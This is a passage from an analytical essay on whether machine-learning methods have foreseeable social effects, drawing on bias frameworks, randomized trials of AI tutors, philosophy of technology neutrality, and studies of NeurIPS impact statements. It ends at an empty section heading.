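Suresh and Guttag wrote their framework because they thought "biased data" had become too vague an explanation for harm. They trace a system from data collection to daily use and identify seven points where harm can enter. They call each one a bias, using the word broadly.

| Type of bias | How harm enters |
|---|---|
| Historical | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unfair, as when texts associate "nurse" with women |
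| Representation | The sample contains too few of the people whom the system will meet |
| Measurement | Developers record a stand-in for what they mean, such as arrests for crimes |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups that need different ones, such as patients whose symptoms differ by sex |
| Learning | Choices made in training widen the gaps in accuracy between groups |
| Evaluation | The test data or the measure of success do not fit the eventual use |
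| Deployment | People use or interpret the output in ways that do not suit it |

These categories can overlap, and one system may have several problems. Most come from decisions that the inventors of a general method do not make. The inventors of an optimizer, for example, do not choose which patients are in a hospital's records, whether arrests will stand in for crimes, or what a judge will think a score means. This is good evidence for the weak claim, because two teams could use the same optimizer and introduce entirely different harms.

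Learning bias is the category closest to the inventors' work. If a training technique raises average accuracy but lowers accuracy on rare cases, the inventors may be able to detect this on benchmarks without knowing who the rare cases will be.

### Three trials of AI tutors

The examples so far rely mostly on arithmetic and reasoning. For AI tutors, researchers have measured effects in several large randomized trials, reported in 2026. The tutors all use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. The trials report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

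In June, Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's trial of Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of the chatbot Gemini. Google's technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools. The researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Scores on a test designed by an outside company rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained more. The report states that the intervention was "not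 a technological fix" and describes the teachers' part as equally essential.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use the Khan Academy practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily sessions for students behind in mathematics. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included practice software without an AI tutor. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

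That gain is similar to what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for keen students, but "most students don't use it that way". Khan Academy's founder emphasises a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

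The third trial, at the University of Maryland, found harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add an AI study assistant to their course websites for a term or to teach without it, and released the results in October as *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and drew on materials the instructors selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 SD lower with access, but the statistical support for this result was weaker.

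| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8 | Middle school students behind in mathematics | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Role of the tutor | Part of lessons planned by teachers | Optional help during required practice | Optional help on a course website |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One term |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
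| Outcome | Independent mathematics test | District mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

The trials in the bottom row differed in the product, the students' ages, the subject, the teachers' role and the outcome measured, as well as in location. Nobody can therefore tell which difference produced the benefit in Africa, the small effect in Tennessee or the harm in Maryland. Effects expressed in standard deviations are also not quite comparable across the trials, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the students in each trial vary.

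Chance may also explain part of the contrast. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes the Tennessee estimates. The Maryland result is well outside that range, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead of simply answering them. If those 15% accounted for the whole 0.29 SD fall, their grades must have dropped by nearly 2 SD on average, which is hardly believable for a tool that many of them opened only once. Bartanen concludes that the effect, if real, must have worked through something other than use of the assistant.

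Another trial makes it even harder to draw a general lesson about universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, ranging from practice tutors to role-playing exercises. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the study of 7,200 students. The researchers credit the instructors' knowledge of their students and contrast this with tools imposed from above. They may be right, but their trial did not compare the two approaches, and it was too small to show which designs worked in which classes.

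Some of these confounding differences matter less than they seem to for the weak claim about methods. Whoever turns a language model into a tutor decides whether it gives answers or hints, and that choice comes after the method is developed. The trials are therefore reasonable evidence that products built with similar methods can have different effects, but poor evidence of how much of the difference comes from the classroom.

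A better test keeps the product the same and changes one feature of its use. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) did this with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. Changing when students could use the tutor therefore made almost as much difference as providing it.

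### Different does not mean unpredictable

Evidence that a technique's effects vary between settings supports the weak claim, but the middle and strong claims also require showing that nobody can predict the variation. Tides, for example, differ greatly from one harbour to the next, but sailors can look them up in a table.

Some of the variation described here is easy to predict. The police could do the face-matching calculation before buying a camera, using only an error rate and rough guesses about the crowd and the list. The program's developers could do it even earlier, before they had a customer, if they imagined a kind of use. They could then warn that an error rate good enough for unlocking a phone is far too high for searching a crowd.

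Researchers have also linked types of application to types of problem. An earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), associates image recognition with unrepresentative data, medical uses with models that lump different patients together, and advisory tools with people responding to the advice in unexpected ways. Although Selbst and colleagues warn about context, they regard several ripple effects as common and well documented, including managers using new technology to tighten control over staff. They think knowing about these effects in advance can help developers avoid them.

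Some results of the tutoring trials were predictable, and others surprised the researchers. The low use of Khanmigo fits what Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, calls the "five-percent problem", the rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. Strong students gained most in Sierra Leone, which was also unsurprising because new educational tools often widen achievement gaps. But Google's researchers had expected modest uptake there, and 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the requested 12 hours. Fischer and colleagues were also surprised, because their result contradicted the worry that students who turn to a tutor too early will learn less.

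These researchers already knew the product, the users and the task, but their expectations proved wrong. An author who waits for a known application before discussing consequences may therefore still have to make an uncertain forecast.

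## Whether a technology has tendencies of its own

The setting in which a technology is used can change its effects on people, but other things matter too. The argument that impact depends on the application starts from the premise that a method affects people only through its uses. That premise does not imply that the method favours no use over any other, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

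*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes two popular versions of the idea that technology is neutral. Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer can be used as readily to build a house as to torture someone. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. These examples show that one tool can serve good and bad ends, but not that it serves all ends equally well, since a hammer is no use for stitching a wound.

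### What the neutrality thesis denies

The *value-neutrality thesis* is the view that technology is morally neutral and that only what people do with it is good or bad. Heyndels finds that many people take it for granted but few philosophers argue for it. The clear exception is the philosopher Joseph Pitt. Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. People endorse things and guns do not. As Heyndels sets it out, Pitt's argument has two premises:

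1. If an artefact (an object that people make for a purpose) embodied moral values, we could identify those values by observation.
2. Nobody can identify moral values in an artefact by observation.

Pitt concludes that no possible artefact embodies moral values, writing that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". A critic could refute this with a single possible counterexample, while still agreeing that hammers are neutral.

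Pitt's thesis is consistent with the claims that a gun makes killing easier, that its designers meant it to, and that selling more guns will lead to more shootings. These claims are about causes and people's intentions, and none of them implies that the gun itself has values, so someone who accepts the thesis can still forecast the effects of guns.

Heyndels rejects the second premise, arguing partly that Pitt's definition confuses a value, such as fairness, with the act of endorsing it. The main objection is that a purely physical description leaves out what makes an object an artefact, which is that somebody made it to do something. Heyndels argues that researchers can discover functions by observation, including harmful ones that nobody intended, as they already do in biology and the social sciences, and can identify values through those functions.

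Heyndels gives the example of a city bench with spikes that stop homeless people from lying down. A physical description would list metal points and the distance between them. An investigator who also read the council's order for the bench and watched who stayed away from it could find out what the spikes were for. Pitt could reply that the order shows the council's values, not the bench's. Heyndels seems to better explain how we ordinarily understand such objects, but both sides can predict that nobody will sleep on the bench. An author writing an impact statement needs that prediction, but doesn't need to settle whether the value belongs to the bench or the council.

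### Winner's two arguments

The political theorist Langdon Winner makes the best-known case against the view that technology is neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and argues that technical objects can affect these arrangements in two ways.

First, a design can settle a dispute in a community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders, installed new moulding machines in a Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than before. The factory abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union had been destroyed. Anyone who judged the machines only by their official use, making castings, would have called them a failure.

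A design can also favour one group without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so buying one made sense only for large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although they produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s, the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot, but someone who knew the machine's price and the size of California's farms could have guessed that large growers would be the ones to buy it.

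Winner also argues that some technologies are political by nature. The stronger version of this argument is that a technology *requires* a certain social arrangement to work. His clearest case is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid, centralised chain of command under any kind of government. The weaker version is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with an arrangement. Supporters of solar power, for instance, say that it suits a democratic society because communities can run small, scattered installations themselves, but they do not say that it requires democracy.

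Winner also distinguishes how a technical system is run from how the society around it is run. A country can keep a nuclear bomb under strict command without becoming authoritarian in other respects. The effects of widespread plutonium fuel may be harder to contain, because governments could cite the fear of theft to justify background checks and wiretaps on ordinary citizens.

Context still matters in Winner's account. Winner grants that a ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Winner also expects the social consequences of solar power to depend on how people set up both the equipment and the institutions around it. So Winner, the most famous opponent of the view that technology is neutral, accepts something very like the weak claim.

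These examples apply only partly to machine learning. A harvester has one known job, so it resembles an application more than a method. A recent extension of Winner's work has the same limitation. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) use the philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of politics to reread Winner's case and then analyse social media algorithms, which, unlike an optimizer, already have a platform and users.

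### The bridges of Long Island

Longo and Coeckelbergh reread Winner's most famous example, which historians dispute. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s, built about 200 low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, wrote that Moses chose these heights to keep poor and black people, who usually travelled by public transport, away from places such as the public park at Jones Beach.

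Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's account of this motive rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who recalled measuring the bridges. Joerges offered more ordinary explanations. Parkways across the United States already barred buses and lorries, with apparently one exception, and higher bridges would have cost considerably more. Visitors could also reach the beaches by other roads.

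A later investigation by the Washington Post, excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, found historians still divided. Kenneth Jackson of Columbia University said Caro was wrong and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had attributed their height to cost. Thomas Campanella of Cornell University, who had also doubted the story, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's bridges were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Caro's engineer had told the truth.

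Campanella's measurements are hard to reconcile with Joerges' claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. A national ban on buses explains why a builder might not bother with high bridges, but not why Moses' bridges were lower than others under the same ban. However, the measurements do not prove what Moses intended, since he may simply have been saving money.

Heyndels points out that the philosophical argument doesn't depend on the story being true, since a possible example would be enough to refute Pitt's claim. Its truth matters more to anyone who wants to predict a technology's effects from its design. A twelve-foot bus certainly cannot pass through a nine-foot gap, but to conclude that poor people will stay off the beach, we also need to know who travels by bus, whether buses may use the road and whether there is another way to get there. As Joerges remarks,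 the bridges would stop luxury buses too. He also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses wrote that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to another, overcrowded beach. If Moses was right, the fare helped keep poor people away, an effect Winner attributed to the bridges.

### Making some actions easier

One view, between treating technologies as neutral and treating them as political, is that they make some actions easier and others harder without determining which ones people will take. The actions that an object makes possible or easy for a particular person are called its *affordances*. For example, a flight of stairs affords climbing to most people but not to someone in a wheelchair.

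Guns are the standard example. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies grants that guns may not kill people by themselves, but argues that they make people much more likely to die in a particular way. Santa Clara University has published a similar argument, that owning a gun does not compel anyone to kill but can incline the owner to act in certain ways. We could test such claims by comparing similar households with and without guns, and we would not first have to decide whether a gun can have values.

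A rough formula makes the idea more precise. Let c₀(a) be the cost of a use a without a method, counting money, time and skill, and let c₁(a) be its cost with the method. The share of the cost that the method saves is

s(a) = 1 − c₁(a)/c₀(a)

If s(a) is the same for every use, the method makes every use easier by the same proportion and is *neutral in effect*. If s(a) is larger for some uses, the method has a tendency towards those uses. This tendency is not a forecast, because a large saving changes nothing if nobody wants the use or the law prevents it, and a small saving may matter a great deal if many people were waiting for the price to drop.

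Pitt's thesis is about neutrality in value. A gun could be neutral in that sense and still be far from neutral in effect, since it helps much more with killing than with hammering in a nail.

### Three learning techniques

Pitt's thesis implies that no learning technique contains moral values, whereas under the other views the answer depends on the technique.

#### A generic optimizer

Muon's update rule contains nothing about the subject of the training data, but it can still help some projects more than others, because computing for training takes up a larger share of some budgets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new optimizer cuts the computing cost of training by 30%. A company building a large language model might spend 80% of its budget on this computing, so its total cost would fall by 24%. A hospital that spends nearly all its money on doctors' labels and clinical trials might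 spend 2% on it, so its total cost would fall by 0.6%.

An optimizer can therefore have a tendency towards projects that need a lot of computing. That tendency is little guide to whether the projects help or harm people, because a charity and a fraudster training similar language models would save the same share of their computing. Winner's first argument may apply to the details of a design. *Orth-Dion*, for example, is meant for training runs that use many machines, so it is most useful to people who have them, much as the harvester suited growers who could afford one. Winner's second argument does not apply, since a student and an army can both run an optimizer.

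#### Recognising people across cameras

This technique takes a picture of a person from one camera and looks for the same person in footage from others. A typical version trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people. The program then searches the footage for the closest match.

A shopping centre could use a computer-vision technique that tracks people to find a lost child or to study how customers move about, and police could use it to follow a demonstrator. The inventor doesn't know how common each use will be. But every use involves following people who need not cooperate or even know they are being followed, so the inventor can identify this tendency before anyone adopts the technique. One way to check how often such a tendency leads to products is to look at patents that build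 on vision research.

Winner's second argument also partly applies to this technique. It is useful only to someone with footage from several cameras, usually a business, a transport authority or the police, and rarely the people filmed. The technique is strongly compatible with a central operator watching many people, though it doesn't require an authoritarian government.

A good objection to this reading is that an author could describe the same mathematics as a way to place pictures of one thing close together, whether that thing is a zebra or a parcel. Described like that, the technique has no obvious tendency to track people. Heyndels' complaint about purely physical descriptions is relevant here, because this description also leaves out what somebody made the technique to do. If the technique relies on clothing and body shape, and its authors trained and tested it on pedestrians, then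 a narrower description that mentions people is more accurate. If it works equally well on zebras, its authors can justifiably describe it more generally. An author can thus make a tendency disappear from a paper by describing the work more generally, without changing the code.

#### Training on data that stays on the device

In a common form of this technique, called federated learning, a company's server sends a model to many phones. Each phone calculates how the model should change to fit its stored data, such as messages or photographs, and sends back only those changes, not the data. The server averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process.

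We can tell from the technique alone that the company can train a model without collecting the raw data, but whether people gain privacy depends on what would have happened otherwise. They gain it if the company would have copied everybody's messages to its servers. But if law or public opinion would have kept the company from using the messages at all, the technique brings private messages into training for the first time. People may then lose some privacy, especially since the changes that phones send back can carry traces of the data.

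As in Winner's first argument, the design also settles one dispute, over where the raw data stay, but leaves open who decides what the model learns. In the version described here, the company running the server decides. It could train the model to correct spelling or to detect which employees are looking for another job, and the data would stay on the phone in both cases. The claim that the technique "protects privacy" is therefore a prediction about its use, as is a warning of surveillance.

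### What researchers value and what their methods do

Some critics of neutrality look for values in research papers instead of in devices. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented some property of the work as desirable, more than 3,500 in all. They started with a few values from earlier writing on ethics and added others as they found them.

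They identified 59 values in the 100 papers. Performance was the most common, appearing in 96. Generalization, continuity with earlier research, numerical evidence and efficiency each appeared in 84 to 89 papers, and novelty in 77. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15% explained even partly how the project connected to a need in society, and 68% mentioned no such need. One paper discussed possible negative effects and another mentioned them. The other 98, including papers on identifying people in images, did neither.

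Over the decade, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. Of the later papers, 79% had an author from a company, company funding, or both.

The broad pattern is probably reliable, although the details are less certain. Pairs of researchers independently marked 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their decisions about values, but much of that agreement could arise by chance when most values are absent from most sentences. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for the values in each paper and higher for discussions of harm and social need. The researchers also deliberately chose papers that had shaped the field. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists the link between values and citations as a question for future work, so we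 should not assume that less famous papers reflect the same priorities. All 100 papers appeared before NeurIPS first asked for impact statements, so the lack of discussion of harm in them shows what authors chose to write when nobody required them to address it.

Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that researchers define these values in ways that tend to concentrate power. Their discussion of efficiency is relevant to optimizers. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued low resource requirements. Many presented evidence that efficiency allows larger models or datasets, but none presented evidence that it helps communities with few resources. These findings are good evidence of what authors hoped for, but weaker evidence of who benefits. Muon's known users include both DeepSeek and the much smaller Portuguese project described earlier.

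*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics (2022)* cites the same study by Birhane and colleagues to support a bigger claim, that models and algorithms "carry values encoded by the researchers and institutions that created them". The study does not establish this. It defines a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is desirable in an antelope. Its percentages describe what researchers endorse, so Pitt could accept all of them.

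Two papers could present the same optimizer, one praising it for allowing bigger models and the other for letting a school train a small model on an old computer. A reader looking for values would find different ones in each paper, but the update rule, and everything it makes easier, would be identical. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) found detailed justifications both for using foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) in medical imaging and for avoiding them, a real case of one technology attracting opposite judgments.

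Researchers' values can still affect methods indirectly, by influencing which ones get built. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that social and political values help shape which broad types of model the field pursues, such as deep learning. Values can also influence the design of a single method. Birhane and colleagues observe that papers usually measure performance by giving every prediction equal weight, which may encourage what Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. A paper's wording can give reason to suspect this bias, but confirming it requires testing the method.

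### Which claims need neutrality

The weak claim, that a method's effects differ between applications, can be true even if the method is not neutral in any sense. A gun has different effects when used by a hunter, a soldier or a toddler, even if it makes killing easier for all of them.

The middle claim, that nobody can determine the net effect before the applications are known, can also be true even if a technology has tendencies of its own. Cross-camera recognition obviously makes people easier to track, but an author who recognizes this may still be unable to say whether the benefit of finding missing children will outweigh the harm of tracking demonstrators. The middle claim fails only when a tendency is strong enough to determine whether the net effect is good or bad.

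Only the strong claim requires a method to be neutral in effect, meaning that it makes no use easier than another. If a method did make some uses easier, and its author could tell which, the author would have something useful to report. Pitt's thesis does not establish this kind of neutrality, because a method without values may still clearly favor some uses. Even neutrality in effect would not be quite enough to support the strong claim, since a method that made every use easier by the same proportion could still increase the total amount of use.

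An author who leaves an impact statement blank because "the method is neutral" is making a factual claim about what the method makes easier, and that claim has to be checked for each method. Muon's inventors could argue fairly well that it favors no particular subject matter, but less well that cheaper computing benefits everyone equally. The inventors of a cross-camera matcher trained on pedestrians could not defend a claim of neutrality at all. They would know enough to mention surveillance, whether or not they would be to blame for a misuse.

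## What researchers wrote when no application was in view

An author may know enough about a method to warn of a likely harm but leave the warning out. In 2020 NeurIPS required every accepted paper to carry an impact statement, even papers about theorems and optimizers. Studies of those statements and several later collections provide good evidence of how often authors had little to say, but much weaker evidence of why.

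### The statements of 2020

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, put the 1,899 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings into random order. They read 300 statements, stopping when new ones added little to the themes they had already found.

In 27 of the 300 statements (9%), authors said their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. Some of them ruled out only direct harm, and some went on to describe benefits. In 30 statements (10%), authors who mentioned that their work was theoretical named possible or indirect effects. One team wrote that its results could help people design security tools that stop online activity from leaking private information. With a sample of 300, each figure could be off by about three percentage points, so the two kinds of statement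 were about equally common.

The most relevant argument here is that consequences are hard to discuss because they depend on the use case. Nanayakkara and colleagues do not say how many authors made it.

Other authors described effects they could identify without choosing an application. One team had found a faster way to fit a family of statistical models, and wrote that researchers without access to a large computing cluster could now use them. Another had found a way to make cheaper devices for running neural networks, and wrote that this could worsen surveillance. Efficiency was a theme in 30% of statements, but authors often presented it as good in itself without saying how the saved time or money would be used. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, although many named only a broad field such as healthcare.

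If consequences depend on the application, the people who build it need to know what to look out for. In 72 statements (24%), authors indicated who should act, sometimes only by implication. They pointed to practitioners, companies, policymakers and other researchers, and a few pointed to themselves. In 22 statements (7.3%), authors recommended action without saying who should take it. In more than two thirds of the statements, authors did neither.

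### Who opted out

Ashurst and colleagues examined all 1,898 papers that remained after the conference took one down, and counted how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement. Because authors had opted out in many different ways, the researchers treated any statement over 60 words as a genuine attempt, then read the 361 shorter ones and judged each by its content.

In 74 cases it was unclear whether the authors had opted out. Some, for instance, implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real-world applications, and one wrote that a method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. The researchers counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10%. These judgements make little difference, since counting none of the unclear cases would have given 7% and counting all of them 11%.

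The 60-word rule may matter more, because 100 words on how a theorem advances its field count as an attempt even if they never mention society. Nanayakkara and colleagues did find statements that described only technical consequences. The 10% figure is therefore a fair estimate of how many authors declined to answer, but it is probably too low for how many wrote nothing about society.

| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length (words) |
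|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and Optimization accounted for 17% of the papers but over 40% of the opt-outs. Three quarters of Theory papers still had some kind of statement, although the organisers had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could decline. This counts somewhat against the strong claim, but neither study tested whether the statements were useful to anyone.

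The figures in the table imply an opt-out rate of about 8% for all the remaining subjects together, about a third of the rate in Optimization. The largest of these subjects were Algorithms, Deep Learning and reinforcement learning, which include many general methods, so having many possible uses does not seem to have kept most authors from discussing impact.

An optimizer such as Muon would naturally be classed under optimization, a category that also includes proofs about how quickly idealised procedures reach an answer. Ashurst and colleagues did not sort opt-outs by reason, so we cannot tell from their figures whether researchers in this category opted out because they saw too many possible uses or none.

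Theory authors who did not opt out also wrote shorter statements. The published averages imply that opt-outs were roughly 30 words long. If that was also true in Theory, the remaining Theory statements averaged about 145 words, compared with just over 200 in Applications.

A known application did not guarantee a long discussion. Computer vision has obvious uses in surveillance, but the discussions in the 96 vision papers within Applications averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average. Those in the 12 health papers averaged 265. Length is only a rough sign of effort, since one sentence naming a specific harm may be more useful than a page of generalities.

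Authors also tended to emphasise benefits over harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". The researchers call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit without using any of those words, for example by writing that a method could help hospitals. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read for meaning, also found that some authors described only benefits and others added a brief caveat about misuse at the end.

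### When statements became optional

In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate impact statement. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched that year's papers and appendices for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 33%. To check the search, they read a dozen of the other papers and found no discussion of impact in them.

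They then analysed a random sample of 231 statements. In 18 of these (7.8%), authors said that theoretical work has no societal impact. That is close to the previous year's 9%, but the figures are hard to compare because in 2021 authors with nothing to say could leave out the statement.

Many authors who discussed harm attributed it to other people's decisions. They imagined malicious users in 14% of statements and warned about use on the wrong task or in the wrong setting in 18%. One team working on video wrote that people could use its approach for "a variety of purposes beyond our control". Authors also passed responsibility to practitioners, to their whole subfield or to future research. They often asked practitioners for "caution" or "care" but gave little further guidance. Only 26 statements proposed a way to reduce a harm, and the authors had already put one into practice in only five.

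In a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups of similar items), researchers wrote that clustering methods in general have potential problems with fairness and privacy, but that their own work should not add any new ones. They were arguing that their step was too small to matter. To make that argument, they had to name two problems that affect a whole family of general methods, and they named them without choosing an application.

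Silence is also common in fields where the uses are well known. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, looked at a 2024 conference on computer analysis of music that offered authors an extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Eight of those only reported approval by a review board, denied that there was a problem or described their data. The other 29 most often raised copyright, followed by the loss of musicians' jobs. Only three mentioned the climate, although Barnett and colleagues think it was relevant to most of them.

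The researchers also surveyed 25 prominent papers on music generation, mostly from established academic groups and large technology companies. Twelve had no ethics statement, and only two discussed copyright infringement. The purpose of a music generator is clear, so uncertainty about its use cannot explain these omissions.

In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from natural language processing papers published in 2022 and 2023. Disclaimers were the most common type. Authors typically wrote that the work raised no concerns, that they had paid their annotators fairly or that they had followed the field's code of ethics. Authors identified no ethical issue in over a third of the papers.

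### Did authors not know the uses?

An author may write little about a method's societal impact because its uses are unknown, because the author gains nothing from writing a better statement, or because nobody has explained what to write.

The opt-out rate was much higher in Theory than in Applications, as we would expect if ignorance of uses were the main cause. Interviews also provide some support for this explanation. A language researcher in *That's important, but* released a demonstration expecting the usual lack of interest, but the public tested it with over a million inputs meant to make it fail. The researcher spent nights fixing the system and eventually issued a public disclaimer.

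Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 current and former industry researchers. Many believed that their research affects society only through products and services, which is close to the first premise of the argument that impact depends on the application. This belief encouraged them to think about possible harms. But they often could not find out when or how their companies' product teams would use the research, and they left it to those teams to consider harms.

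They did not know the answer, partly because of poor communication within their company, where a colleague might have known it. Researchers who publish an optimizer have no such colleague to ask about most of its future users.

Other evidence suggests that authors sometimes know of applications they don't write about. Liu and colleagues quote two ethics reviews of the same NeurIPS paper. One reviewer called it very "upstream" but thought it would have benefited from some discussion of possible applications. The other complained that the authors had largely ignored possible harms. The authors disputed part of the criticism but promised to discuss specific applications in social robotics and surveillance. This is a single case, and the ethics reviewers saw only papers that somebody had already flagged, so it does not show how many other authors could name uses when asked.

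Researchers can sometimes foresee how a theoretical result might be misused without knowing its specific application. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives mathematical limits on how well certain language models can reason. In answer to the NeurIPS checklist, its authors warned that people could cite these limits to certify a model as reliable instead of testing it on the task at hand.

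### Did they have a reason to try?

The conference gave authors little reason to write a good statement in 2020, because reviewers could not reject a paper solely for a poor one. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three quarters believed that nobody had considered the statements. One respondent said, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it," and some saw the task as a "bureaucratic constraint".

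Some respondents were hostile to the requirement, but others valued being made to reflect. The survey was small. Abuhamad and Rheault distributed it through online research channels and social media, so people with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to answer.

All 20 interviewees in *That's important, but* said that researchers should think about unintended consequences, but ten said they did not spend enough time on it and four said they spent none. Several blamed the pressure to publish quickly. One had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency "to spy on people". That researcher had not anticipated this, but had come to terms with the work because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

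The most direct evidence about incentives comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected papers together with their reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446 that later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each:

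- In 217, the authors made no visible change related to the concern.
- In 153, they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms.
- In 76 (17%), they changed the methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details or obtaining consent.

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, when the reviewers no longer had any influence. We would expect this if authors write for the people who decide on their papers.

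However, many of these flags concerned matters such as privacy and consent, where the authors already had the relevant facts, so the study provides little evidence about general methods with unknown uses. It also omits any project that authors abandoned because of a flag, and three interviews are too few to establish why the other projects changed so little.

Weak incentives do not fully explain what researchers wrote, either. In 2020, some wrote far more than the conference asked for. The longest statement, in the paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

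### Did they know what to write?

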